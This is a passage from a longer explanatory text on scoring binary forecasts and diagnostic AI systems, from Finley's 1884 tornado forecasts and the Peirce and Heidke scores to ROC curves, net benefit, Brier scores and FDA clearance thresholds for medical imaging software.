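Never forecasting a tornado now scores 0. Later meteorologists reinvented this ratio as the "threat score" and the "critical success index". Machine-learning researchers more often use a close relative, the F1 score, which counts hits twice:

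F1 = (2 × 28) / (2 × 28 + 72 + 23) = 0.37

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity and has the same formula as the Dice score for outlines. It always ranks systems in the same order as Gilbert's ratio, since one can be calculated from the other.

Gilbert wasn't satisfied with his ratio, because its value depends on how common the event is. If the event is "no tornado", Finley's forecasts score 0.97, and someone who never forecasts a tornado scores 0.98. Ignoring correct negatives therefore closes the loophole only when the event being scored is the rare outcome.

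Gilbert therefore estimated how many hits Finley would have got by chance. With 100 warnings and a tornado in 51 of 2,803 cases, the expected number is 100 × 51 / 2,803, or 1.8. Subtracting this from the top and bottom of the ratio gives 26.2 / 121.2, or 0.22. The corrected ratio is now called the Gilbert skill score or the equitable threat score.

The Heidke score makes a similar correction to accuracy. A forecaster who issued 100 warnings at random would expect 1.8 hits and 2,653.8 correct negatives, for 2,655.6 correct forecasts in all. Finley had 2,708. The score is the share of the possible improvement that he achieved:

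Heidke score = (2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 52.4 / 147.4 = 0.36

This chance-corrected score is named after Paul Heidke because of a 1926 paper, but the mathematician Myrick Doolittle had worked it out in 1888. Doolittle didn't recommend it, because he thought it pointless to average successes of such different kinds. He wrote that removing chance from the average "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

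The philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce took another route, in a short paper of November 1884. He imagined that an infallible witness had made some fraction *i* of the forecasts, and that an ignorant witness had made the rest, saying "tornado" at a fixed rate *j* whatever the weather. Tornadoes would then be forecast in a share *i* + (1 − *i*)*j* of the cases where one occurred, and in a share (1 − *i*)*j* of the cases where none did. The first share is the sensitivity. The second is the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. Subtracting one from the other leaves *i*:

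Peirce score = sensitivity − false-alarm rate = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52

Finley's table is what Peirce would expect from someone who consulted the infallible witness 52% of the time and, in the remaining cases, forecast a tornado at random about 5.5% of the time. In medicine, the quantity that equals 52% here is known as Youden's J, after a 1950 paper, and is usually written as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

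### What useless forecasters score

Each of these scores can be tested with trivial baselines on Finley's data. The last row uses the average counts for someone who issues 100 warnings at random.

| | Accuracy | Gilbert's ratio | F1 | Heidke | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley | 96.6% | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Never warning | 98.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always warning | 1.8% | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0 | 0 |
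| 100 random warnings | 94.7% | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0 | 0 |

The Heidke and Peirce scores correct for chance by giving zero to answers unrelated to the input, whatever the prevalence. Withdrawing half of Finley's warnings by coin toss no longer helps either, because it would halve both his sensitivity and his false-alarm rate and so lower his Peirce score from 0.52 to 0.26.

*Equitability Revisited*, by Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, explains that the equitable threat score doesn't fully meet this standard, despite its name. The average score of random forecasts approaches zero only as the sample becomes very large. In the smallest possible case, there are two days, one tornado and one warning placed at random. The warning is right half the time, scoring 1, and wrong half the time, scoring −1/3, so forecasts with no skill average 1/3. With 2,803 forecasts the discrepancy is negligible.

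The useless forecasters in the table have an F1 near zero only because tornadoes are rare. Always flagging gives a sensitivity of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). This is 0.036 in Finley's data and 0.67 if half the cases are positive. In the children's X-ray collection described earlier, where 62.5% of the test images show pneumonia, answering "pneumonia" every time gives an F1 of 0.77. A system that found 60% of the pneumonias with a false-alarm rate of 5% would rank lower, with an F1 of 0.74.

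F1 has no fixed value for chance performance. Ebert and Milne point out that the same F1 score can be better than chance on one data set and worse than chance on another. Finley's 0.37 is about 15 times the score expected from random warnings. On the pneumonia images, flagging a random half of the children would give an F1 score of about 0.56. Readers therefore need the prevalence to interpret an F1 score or, better, the score of a trivial baseline on the same data.

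One good reason to use F1 anyway is that it doesn't need the number of correct negatives, which is sometimes unknown or, as with software that marks lesions on a scan, meaningless. This reason doesn't apply to tornado forecasts or whole-patient decisions, where correct negatives can be counted.

Some scores that correct for chance still depend on prevalence. The next table applies the mammography system from the earlier example, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, to 10,000 women, of whom either 60 or 5,000 have cancer.

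| Women with cancer | Accuracy | F1 | Heidke | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 87.5% | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Only the Peirce score stays the same, because it is calculated from sensitivity and specificity alone. The Heidke score is zero for random flagging at any prevalence, but for a useful system it varies greatly with prevalence. This system's Heidke score would be well below Finley's in the screening population and well above his in the balanced one.

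### What counts as chance

Random flagging is also a very weak baseline. Suppose half of all tornado cases, but only a tenth of the other cases, fell in two districts. Someone who always issued warnings there and never anywhere else would have a Peirce score of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. They would do better than chance on every chance-corrected score in the table because location carries information about tornadoes, even though they did no weather forecasting.

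People raised versions of this problem early on. Henry Helm Clayton, a meteorologist who took up Gilbert's method in 1889, wanted forecasts to beat predictions that anyone could make from the local climate. Halbert suspects that Finley's forecasts would not have done so, but gives no calculation.

In *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), Hazen objected to Gilbert's scoring for almost the opposite reason, because he thought it too harsh. If a tornado struck five miles outside the district where Finley had forecast it, Gilbert's ratio counted the forecast as a false alarm and the tornado as a miss. Finley's forecasts for June 1885 had 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses, for a ratio of 15%. Hazen gave partial credit for tornadoes near the right district, which raised the figure to 49%.

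The complaint about borders is fair, and it applies equally to software that marks a lesion slightly off-centre. But a random warning will often be near a tornado too, and Hazen didn't estimate how much partial credit random warnings would get. So the 49% can't be compared with Gilbert's chance-corrected figures, and it isn't clear how much of the increase reflects skill that the stricter rule had missed.

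### A loophole in the other direction

Scoring forecasters on accuracy encourages them to issue too few warnings, but the Peirce score can encourage them to issue too many. In Finley's data, turning a miss into a hit adds 1/51 to the Peirce score and an extra false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so one extra hit offsets about 54 false alarms.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 3% chance of a tornado. A warning has a 3% chance of raising the Peirce score by 1/51 and a 97% chance of lowering it by 1/2,752, so on average it adds about 0.0002 and is worth issuing. The break-even point is a risk of 51/2,803, or 1.8%, which is exactly the prevalence of tornadoes. A forecaster therefore maximises the Peirce score by issuing a warning whenever the risk is higher than average.

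The Peirce score can rise even when most of the added warnings are false. If Finley had issued 500 more warnings and only 10 of them had been right, his Peirce score would have risen from 0.52 to 0.54. His precision would have dropped from 28% to 6%, his F1 from 0.37 to 0.12, and his Heidke score from 0.36 to 0.09. The mammography system could add even more false alarms, about 166 for each extra cancer it caught, before its Peirce score fell. To maximize that score, a clinic would call back every woman whose mammogram suggested a cancer risk above 0.6%.

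This loophole is milder than the one in accuracy. Always issuing a warning still scores zero, and extra warnings raise the score only if tornadoes follow them slightly more often than the overall tornado rate. Catching ten more tornadoes might even justify 490 false alarms, but the score weighs the two by the number of tornadoes, without any information about how much harm a false alarm or a miss does.

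*Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from the Australian weather-research centre CAWCR, describes how the Peirce score approaches plain sensitivity when events are rare, because the false-alarm rate stays small even when most warnings are wrong.

### Ebert and Milne's case for the Peirce score

The philosophers Ebert and Milne know about this tendency and defend the Peirce score anyway. They argue that it is the only skill score in the forecasting literature that suits rare and severe events, because only it meets all three requirements: it corrects for chance, has the right "direction of fit", and penalises misses more than false alarms.

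The need to correct for chance rules out accuracy and counts against Gilbert's ratio and F1. Direction of fit, a less familiar idea, comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, he has made the mistake, whereas if the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the detective has. Forecasters are like the detective because their forecasts are supposed to match the world.

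Ebert and Milne therefore argue that a skill score should hold the weather fixed and measure how well the forecasts match it. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate do this, because their denominators are the numbers of tornado and non-tornado cases, respectively. Precision divides by the number of warnings, so it holds the forecasts fixed and measures how well the weather matched them. Doolittle had recognized the difference in 1885. If a djinn who makes tornadoes appear wherever someone has forecast them replaces Peirce's infallible witness, the same algebra produces a score based on precision. F1 mixes the two approaches because it combines precision with sensitivity.

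Their objection to the Heidke score is more technical. Its denominator starts with the 2,803 cases a perfect forecaster would get right and subtracts the number that someone issuing 100 warnings at random, as many as Finley did, would get right on average. But a perfect forecaster would have issued only 51 warnings. Someone who issued 51 at random would be right 2,702.9 times on average, so a perfect forecaster owes the other 100.1 successes to skill. Finley had 52.4 successes beyond chance, and 52.4 / 100.1 is 0.52, the Peirce score again. This is probably the best argument for preferring the Peirce score to Heidke's, because it shows that the two differ only in what they treat as perfect.

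For the third requirement, Ebert and Milne compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. Forecaster A has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and forecaster B has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. Both have an accuracy of 98.8% and a Heidke score of 0.62. The Peirce score is higher for A (0.82) than for B (0.50), which is the right order if a missed avalanche is much worse than a needless road closure.

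### The case against it

Doolittle complained in 1885 that Peirce's method attached very little importance to the proportion of forecasts that came true (precision). Direction of fit is only a partial answer, because it explains why precision is a poor measure of a forecaster's skill, but people who receive warnings still need to know how often the warnings are right. In 1887 Adolphus Greely, the head of the Signal Corps, believed that forecasting a tornado somewhere in a state would do more harm than the tornado itself, even if the forecast was certain to be right, because the area at risk was so much larger than the area hit.

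The third requirement is open to a stronger objection. Misses should often count for more than false alarms, but the Peirce score weights the two by prevalence alone. If the share of women with cancer doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%, a missed cancer would count as much as 82 false alarms instead of 166, although it would be just as dangerous to the woman who had it. Ebert and Milne accept that this weighting would become a liability for severe events that are common, but even for rare events it would be right only by coincidence.

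In the avalanche study, the choice of score affects how much evidence the method should require before it warns. In the Swiss data, the Peirce score is highest when the method requires 2 similar past days with an avalanche, and the Heidke score when it requires 3. In a Scottish data set, the figures are 3 and 5. Ebert and Milne recommend the lower values. They concede that the Peirce score encourages more warnings than the Heidke score, but regard how many is too many as a separate question.

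Ebert and Milne make a good case for using the Peirce score to judge whether a set of forecasts shows skill. Their case for using it to tune a warning system is weaker, because tuning requires a judgement about how bad a missed event is compared with a false alarm, and the score doesn't include that judgement. The two uses are hard to separate when the score sets the threshold.

The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen doubted that any single number would be enough. He called Gilbert's and Peirce's measures ingenious but "one sided", and compared the search for one figure to putting a number on the worth of a person or a nation. He preferred to publish the full table and show what weather had followed each kind of forecast. For Finley's forecasts, that means reporting that tornadoes followed 28% of the tornado forecasts and 0.9% of the others.

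### When the event becomes very rare

Even chance-corrected scores become less useful as events become more extreme. In *The extreme dependency score*, Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) studied 6,266 UK Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir, Scotland, from 1998 to 2003. As they raised the amount of rainfall that counted as an event, accuracy approached 100% for every method, including random forecasts, while the Peirce, Heidke and equitable threat scores all shrank towards zero.

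This makes it look as if nobody can forecast extreme rain with any skill, and makes good and bad systems hard to tell apart. The Peirce score falls because sensitivity tends to fall as the event becomes more extreme, not directly because the event is rarer. If the same kind of event happened less often, the score would be unaffected.

Ferro (2007), in *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events*, modeled this decline. Suppose events have prevalence *p* and the system issues exactly as many warnings as there are events. If the warnings are random, hits make up *p* × *p*, or *p*², of all cases. For a real system, the share is roughly proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/η, where η is between 0 and 1 and depends on the system. Random warnings have an η of 0.5, and a higher η means skill fades more slowly.

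Stephenson and colleagues turned this into a score:

extreme dependency score = 2 log(*p*) / log(share of cases that are hits) − 1

For very rare events the score approaches 2η − 1, which is 0 for random warnings and 1 for perfect ones. At Eskdalemuir it settled near 0.65 for the Met Office forecasts and 0.35 for the rule "the next six hours will be like the last six", a difference that did not show in the older scores. Those values imply that each time the event becomes ten times rarer, the Met Office keeps about 62% of its sensitivity and the simple rule about 33%, compared with 10% for random warnings.

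But the formula leaves out false alarms. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledged this and advised reporting the ratio of warnings to events alongside the score. Other researchers soon pointed out that the omission was serious. The repair had reopened a loophole that Gilbert, Doolittle and Peirce had closed in the 1880s. If a forecaster always issues a warning, every event is a hit, the two logarithms are equal, and the score is a perfect 1.

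A symmetric version followed in 2009. It replaces 2 log(*p*) with log(*p*) + log(*q*), where *q* is the share of cases that get a warning. Always issuing a warning now scores 0. Ferro and Stephenson found, however, that the score still changes with prevalence when a system's sensitivity and specificity do not, and in 2011 they proposed two replacements. The simpler one uses only the sensitivity *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*:

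extremal dependence index = (log *F* − log *H*) / (log *F* + log *H*)

The symmetric extremal dependence index adds terms for 1 − *F* and 1 − *H*, so its value stays the same if "event" and "non-event" swap places. The table gives all four scores for Finley's forecasts and for always issuing a warning. The last two columns come from Ferro and Stephenson's artificial example of a system with 55% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate.

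| Score | Finley | Always warning | Example, 10% prevalence | Example, 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme dependency score | 0.74 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Symmetric version | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Extremal dependence index | 0.72 | Undefined | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Symmetric extremal dependence index | 0.75 | Undefined | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The new indices don't depend on prevalence, approach a meaningful limit as events become rarer, and give ordinary random warnings a score of zero. *Evaluation of SPC Outlooks using the Symmetric Extremal Dependency Index* (Hitchens and Brooks, 2014) later applied the symmetric index to US severe-storm outlooks. Odak, Perić and Lozuk tested the simpler index on wind forecasts in *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)* (2026). They were surprised to find it consistent for frequent events as well as rare ones, though it kept some known limitations.

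One of those limitations resembles the old loophole. Ferro and Stephenson note that the extremal dependence index equals 1 whenever there are no misses, as long as there is at least one hit, one false alarm and one correct negative. In Finley's data, a forecaster could therefore issue a warning in 2,802 cases, leave out one chosen at random, and have a 98.2% chance of a perfect score, because that is the chance that the omitted case has no tornado. The symmetric index avoids this by being undefined whenever any cell of the table is empty. This is inconvenient for small test sets of rare events, which often have an empty cell.

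Ferro and Stephenson recommend recalibrating first by moving the threshold until the number of warnings equals the number of events. False alarms and misses are then equal, so a forecaster with no misses has no false alarms either, and the trick no longer works. But recalibration requires a graded forecast, such as millimetres of rain, and Finley recorded only "favourable" or "unfavourable". The mammography system does give graded scores, so its developers could raise the threshold until it flagged just 60 women in 10,000. The index would then help them compare the underlying model with a rival, but it wouldn't reflect the clinic's actual practice of calling back 545.

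## Weighing missed disease against false alarms

Flagging all 10,000 women in the screening example gives a sensitivity of 100%, and flagging none gives a specificity of 100%. Adding flags never lowers sensitivity, and removing them never lowers specificity.

Requiring minimums for both sensitivity and specificity rules out systems that flag every woman, no women, or a random share of them without using the images, but only if the two minimums add up to well over 100%. A system that flags a random share *q* of the women has an expected sensitivity of *q* and an expected specificity of 1 − *q*, which always add up to 100%. No value of *q* meets targets of 80% for both, but flagging 95% of the women at random would be expected to meet targets of 95% sensitivity and 5% specificity.

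### Paired targets in US clearances

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has accepted paired targets of this kind. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's review. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. After discussions with the FDA, the team decided that the trial would succeed only if it ruled out a sensitivity below 75% and also ruled out a specificity below 77.5%. The team fixed the system's threshold in advance, and an outside company kept the developer away from the system and the results until the data were final.

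IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild disease and did not flag 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, and the lower bounds of the confidence intervals (81.8% and 88.3%) exceeded both minimums. The FDA then authorised the system, the first of its kind in any field of medicine.

A system could also score well on both sensitivity and specificity by declining to answer for every difficult patient. IDx-DR rejects photographs it rates too poor to judge, so Abràmoff and colleagues needed a third figure, the share of people who got a usable answer, which was 96.1%. The system gave no usable answer for 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. Counting all 33 as errors would lower the unadjusted sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2% and the specificity from 89.5% to 86.3%, so rejections explain little of the result.

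Triage software, which moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue, is customarily expected to reach 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Under the US rule in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, developers must report diagnostic accuracy with its statistical uncertainty. In March, the FDA (2026) cleared Annalise Enterprise, which checks brain scans for strokes. The developer's summary describes the 80% bar as "typical, but not prescriptive". The FDA had also cleared the older product the developer used for comparison, which had a sensitivity of 63.5% and a specificity of 95.1%.

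Developers also differ in how strictly they apply the 80% thresholds. The FDA (2025) cleared software from Aidoc that looks for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. In a test on 509 scans, the lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity were 88.2% and 89.2%, both well above 80%. A year later the FDA (2026) cleared Aidoc's software that looks for blocked brain arteries for use on an additional type of scan. Aidoc counted the thresholds as met because the estimates were 81.4% and 85.5%, although the lower limits were 71.6% and 78%.

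The FDA had already cleared the same algorithm for ordinary scans, which may explain the looser standard. The difference is still substantial. The confidence interval for sensitivity implies a sample of about 86 patients with blockages, and a system with a true sensitivity of 75% would score above 80% on a sample that size about one time in six.

Paired targets also can't rank the systems that pass. Aidoc's dissection software has four additional threshold settings, all of which meet the 80% goals. The most sensitive has 95.6% sensitivity and 88.2% specificity, and the most specific has 86.3% and 97.7%. If 250 of 10,000 scans showed a dissection, the more sensitive setting would find 239 of them and raise about 1,150 false alarms, while the more specific one would find 216 and raise about 220. The more sensitive setting therefore raises about 40 more false alarms for each extra dissection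 it finds, and the targets provide no basis for deciding whether that is worthwhile.

### The ROC curve

A system's sensitivity and specificity depend on its threshold, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows them at every threshold. To draw the curve, an evaluator starts with a threshold so high that the system flags no one, then lowers it step by step until the system flags everyone. At each step, the evaluator plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis.

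The next table does this for the mammography system. It includes the original threshold, the higher one that scored better on accuracy in the earlier example, and an invented lower one.

| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| High | 30 | 170 | 50% | 1.7% |
| Original | 48 | 497 | 80% | 5% |
| Low | 54 | 1,988 | 90% | 20% |
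| Flag everyone | 60 | 9,940 | 100% | 100% |

Joining the five points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. As Klontzas and colleagues explain, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Pairing each of the 60 women who have cancer with each of the 9,940 who don't gives 60 × 9,940 = 596,400 pairs. An area of 0.91 means that the system gives the woman with cancer the higher score in about 545,000 of these pairs, with ties counting as half.

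A system that gives every woman the same score ties on every pair, so the area under its curve is 0.5. No threshold can separate the women, so the curve has only two points, "flag no one" and "flag everyone", and the line between them cuts the square in half. Random scores also give an area of 0.5 on average. Both results hold at any prevalence, so using the area closes the loophole that lets a system do well on accuracy by never flagging anyone.

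### What the area leaves out

The area under the curve doesn't depend on the threshold that a hospital uses. Innolitics' *K253818 · Harrison-AI Medical Pty, Ltd.*, a database entry on the clearance, lists an area of 0.952 for Annalise Enterprise on thin-slice scans. Its settings for those scans range from 89.2% sensitivity and 84.1% specificity to 84.5% sensitivity and 93.1% specificity. Among 1,000 patients without a stroke, the first setting would produce 159 false alarms and the second would produce 69.

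Much of the area also comes from thresholds that no clinic would choose. In the mammography example, 83% of it lies at false-alarm rates above 20%. Suppose a second system finds 70% of cancers at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 98% at a rate of 20%. Its area is 0.94, higher than the first system's 0.91, but at the 5% rate it finds 42 cancers while the first finds 48.

The area also does not measure calibration. A system is calibrated if its scores are accurate as probabilities, so that about 3% of the women it gives a 3% risk have cancer. The area depends only on the order of the scores, so a system that gave every woman with cancer a score of 0.52 and every other woman 0.51 would have a perfect area of 1. Poor calibration is fairly common in practice. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) describes an Australian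 lightning forecast whose probabilities were much too high over the tropical seas north of the country. The forecast's developers then changed how they calibrated it.

Finally, the area doesn't reflect how prevalence affects precision. The next table extends the earlier comparison between a balanced test set and the screening population, again with sensitivity at 80% and specificity at 95%.

| Women with cancer, of 10,000 | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
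|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 300 | 240 | 485 | 33% |
| 60 | 48 | 497 | 8.8% |
| 10 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

Aidoc's dissection software shows the same effect. Of the 509 test scans, 205 showed a dissection, and the reported sensitivity and specificity imply about 190 hits and 22 false alarms, a precision of 90%. The FDA's published summary lists the precision as 24.7%, which fits a prevalence of about 2.5%, so Aidoc seems to have recalculated it for a more realistic mix of patients. A hospital that calculated precision from the test set would expect one in ten flags to be a false alarm, when about three in four would be.

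Klontzas and colleagues recommend adding the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity, when prevalence is low. They warn that the ROC area can be misleadingly high because negative cases dominate. That wording is a little unfair, since the ROC area doesn't rise as a disease gets rarer. It misleads people who use it to judge how far they can trust a flag. The precision-recall area is a better guide to that, but its value for a useless system varies with prevalence. Giving everyone the same score yields an area equal to the prevalence, which is 0.006 in the screening example and 0.5 in a balanced test set.

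Even sensitivity can change from one population to another, because severe disease is usually easier to see. In its trial, IDx-DR detected 87% of all the cases it was designed to find, but 37 of the 38 that threatened a person's sight. Its sensitivity would therefore have been higher on a test set of mostly severe cases. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the trial's less selective choice of patients and partly to its more demanding reference standard, which used better photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina.

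### The right patient, the wrong spot

All these measures are calculated per patient, so a system gets full credit for flagging a patient with cancer even if it marks the wrong place. Google's system marked the precise lesion in only 58.1% of the interval cancers it had flagged. If the same share applied to the 48 hits in the example, about 28 marks would be in the right place. Sensitivity for correctly located cancers would then be 47% instead of 80%, but the ROC curve for whole patients would not change.

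This matters less for triage software. Aidoc's alerts include an unmarked preview image, and a radiologist still reads the full scan, so a flag raised for the wrong reason can still get a patient seen sooner. It matters more when radiologists rely on the marks. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities, lists the number of marks and their distance from the abnormality among the factors that may affect clinicians' performance. Developers of such software have to show that it helps people read the images better.

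The usual fix is the free-response ROC curve, which plots the share of lesions that the system marks closely enough against the average number of false marks per image. Each mark has its own score, so lowering the threshold adds both correct and false marks. A mark in the wrong breast now counts as a false mark, and the unmarked cancer counts as a miss.

The result depends on how much overlap is required for a hit. Suppose the expert and the system each draw a square box 20 millimetres wide around a lesion, and the system's box is 10 millimetres too far to the right. The shared area is a third of the total area covered by the two boxes. Under a cut-off of 0.1 this is a hit, but under a cut-off of 0.5 it is both a miss and a false mark. A loose cut-off also allows imprecise boxes to count as hits. With a cut-off of 0.1, a square box almost 63 millimetres wide would be a hit if it contained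 the expert's whole box, even though its area would be nearly ten times as large.

Evaluators must also decide how many marks to allow. A trivial baseline could cover a 200-by-100-millimetre image with a grid of 50 boxes, each 20 millimetres wide. Wherever a lesion of that size lies, at least one box overlaps at least a quarter of it, giving a ratio of at least 1/7, or 0.14. Under the 0.1 cut-off, this baseline finds every such lesion without looking at the image. The curve shows the problem, since the grid produces about 50 false marks on each normal image, but a report that quoted only the highest sensitivity would hide it.

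A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of false marks per image for every system, and the curve doesn't show whether that number should be 0.1, 1 or 4. The horizontal axis has no fixed upper limit, so there is no standard total area either. A variant called alternative free-response ROC replaces this axis with the share of images that have at least one false mark, which can't exceed 100%. But once an image has one false mark, further false marks with lower scores on that image don't worsen the system's result.

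Counting lesions also gives more weight to patients who have many of them. If one patient has 20 liver tumours and 20 others have one each, a system that finds every tumour in the first patient and none in the others has a sensitivity of 50%, although it has missed 20 of the 21 patients.

### Net benefit

Choosing between thresholds requires a judgement about how many false alarms one extra hit is worth. Net benefit makes that judgement part of the score. The clinic first chooses a risk threshold *t*, the risk of cancer at which it would be equally willing to call a woman back or leave her alone. Then, for *n* women:

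net benefit = hits / *n* − (false alarms / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

The weight *t*/(1 − *t*) is the odds at the chosen risk threshold, *t*. If a clinic is undecided about calling back a woman whose risk of cancer is 1%, it gives equal weight to a 1% chance of finding a cancer and a 99% chance of a needless call-back. One hit is therefore worth 99 false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, one hit is worth 9 false alarms.

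At 1%, the mammography system's net benefit is 48/10,000 − (497/10,000)/99, or about 0.0043 per woman. This is equivalent to finding 43 cancers per 10,000 women with no false alarms. The table uses this unit.

| Threshold setting | Net benefit at 1% risk | Net benefit at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Flag no one | 0 | 0 |
| High (30 hits, 170 false alarms) | 28.3 | 11.1 |
| Original (48 hits, 497 false alarms) | 43.0 | −7.2 |
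| Low (54 hits, 1,988 false alarms) | 33.9 | −166.9 |
| Flag everyone | −40.4 | −1,044.4 |

At a risk threshold of 1%, the original setting is the best of the five. At 10%, the high setting is best, and the original setting is worse than flagging no one, because net benefit is positive only when precision is above the risk threshold and the original setting's precision is 8.8%. Flagging everyone has a precision equal to the prevalence, so its net benefit is positive only for a clinic that would call back women with a risk below 0.6%.

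A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of risk thresholds, usually with lines for two trivial baselines, flagging everyone and flagging no one. The original setting beats both at any risk threshold from about 0.13% to 8.8%.

Someone still has to choose the weight. Doctors, patients and managers may disagree about it, and a developer could pick whichever value makes a product look best. But other scores also contain a weight, even though it is unstated. Accuracy treats one hit as worth one false alarm, which amounts to a risk threshold of 50%, and few people would choose that for cancer screening if asked. The Peirce score sets the threshold at the prevalence, here 0.6%.

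A decision curve also lets people agree on a setting without agreeing on an exact risk threshold. The original setting is the best of the five at any threshold between 0.4% and 5.2%, so a doctor who would accept 30 false alarms per cancer and a manager who would accept only 20 can both support it. If the manager would accept only 10, which corresponds to a threshold of about 9%, the high setting is better for the manager, and the two would choose differently. Net benefit can't resolve this disagreement, but it shows that they differ over how many false alarms are acceptable per cancer found.

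The method also counts a harmless cancer as a full hit, so finding ten of them would add 10 to every figure in the original setting's row. And it has to use the clinic's own prevalence, because on a test set where half the women had cancer, the same system would have a positive net benefit at any risk threshold up to 94%.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

If a system reports probabilities, evaluators can score them directly instead of first turning them into flags. Loveday and colleagues argue that any overall score for such forecasts should be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

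The most widely used proper score is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *x*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when *x* = *p*, so honesty is the best strategy. This would not hold if the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If a radiologist believed that a woman had a 3% risk of cancer, reporting 3% would give an expected penalty of 0.058, while reporting 0% would give 0.030. The radiologist would do best to report no risk for every woman whose risk was below 50%, which is the same loophole that accuracy has.

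Forecasters sometimes adjust probabilities for other reasons. Over most of tropical Australia in summer, they raise the chance of a thunderstorm to at least 30% whenever the chance of rain exceeds 34%, which makes a thunderstorm icon appear on public forecasts. If thunderstorms occurred less often than that, the adjustment would worsen the Brier score.

A score can be proper without being useful. Loveday and colleagues count the misclassification rate, which is 1 minus accuracy, as a proper score. It gives a forecaster no reason to lie, but it treats a 1% risk and a 49% risk as the same forecast. The Brier score has a milder version of this weakness when events are rare. The table shows this by comparing four ways of assigning probabilities to the 10,000 women. It also includes the logarithmic score, another proper score, which penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability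 it gave to what happened.

| Forecast | ROC area | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for everyone | 0.5 | 0.0060 | Infinite |
| 0.6% for everyone | 0.5 | 0.0060 | 0.037 |
| 8.8% for flagged women, 0.13% for the rest | 0.875 | 0.0056 | 0.025 |
| 90% for flagged women, 10% for the rest | 0.875 | 0.0507 | 0.217 |

The last two rows divide the women in the same way, so their ROC areas are equal. The Brier score has the advantage of distinguishing them, and is nine times worse for the uncalibrated probabilities. But predicting 0% for everyone gets a Brier score of 0.0060, which looks nearly perfect and is only slightly worse than the 0.0056 of a useful, calibrated system. Calibration alone doesn't identify a useful system either, since predicting 0.6% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but can't help a clinic decide whom to call back.

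Loveday and colleagues therefore split the average score into three parts:

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast, which here gives everyone a probability of 0.6%. Discrimination is how much better than this the forecasts would score after recalibration, and miscalibration is how much recalibration would improve their current score. Neither constant forecast in the table has any discrimination. The 90% and 10% forecasts have as much discrimination as the calibrated ones, so their developers could fix them by changing the probabilities, without retraining the model.

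Proper scores also contain a choice of weights. The Brier score is equivalent to giving each false alarm a penalty of *t* and each miss a penalty of 1 − *t*, the same ratio as in net benefit, then averaging over every risk threshold *t* from 0 to 100% and doubling the result. Half of that range is above 50%, where no screening clinic would set its threshold. The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100%, which suits rare diseases better. But a single cancer in a woman whose forecast was 0% makes the average infinite, however good the other 9,999 forecasts are.

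The choice of risk threshold can change which system looks better. When Loveday and colleagues compared thunderstorm forecasts for tropical Australian waters, meteorologists beat the existing automated system at some thresholds and lost to it at others. The researchers recommend plotting performance at each threshold alongside any overall score, so that a city that would cancel fireworks at a 60% chance of a storm can check how well the forecasts perform at that threshold.

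## Empty scans and small lesions in tumour outlining

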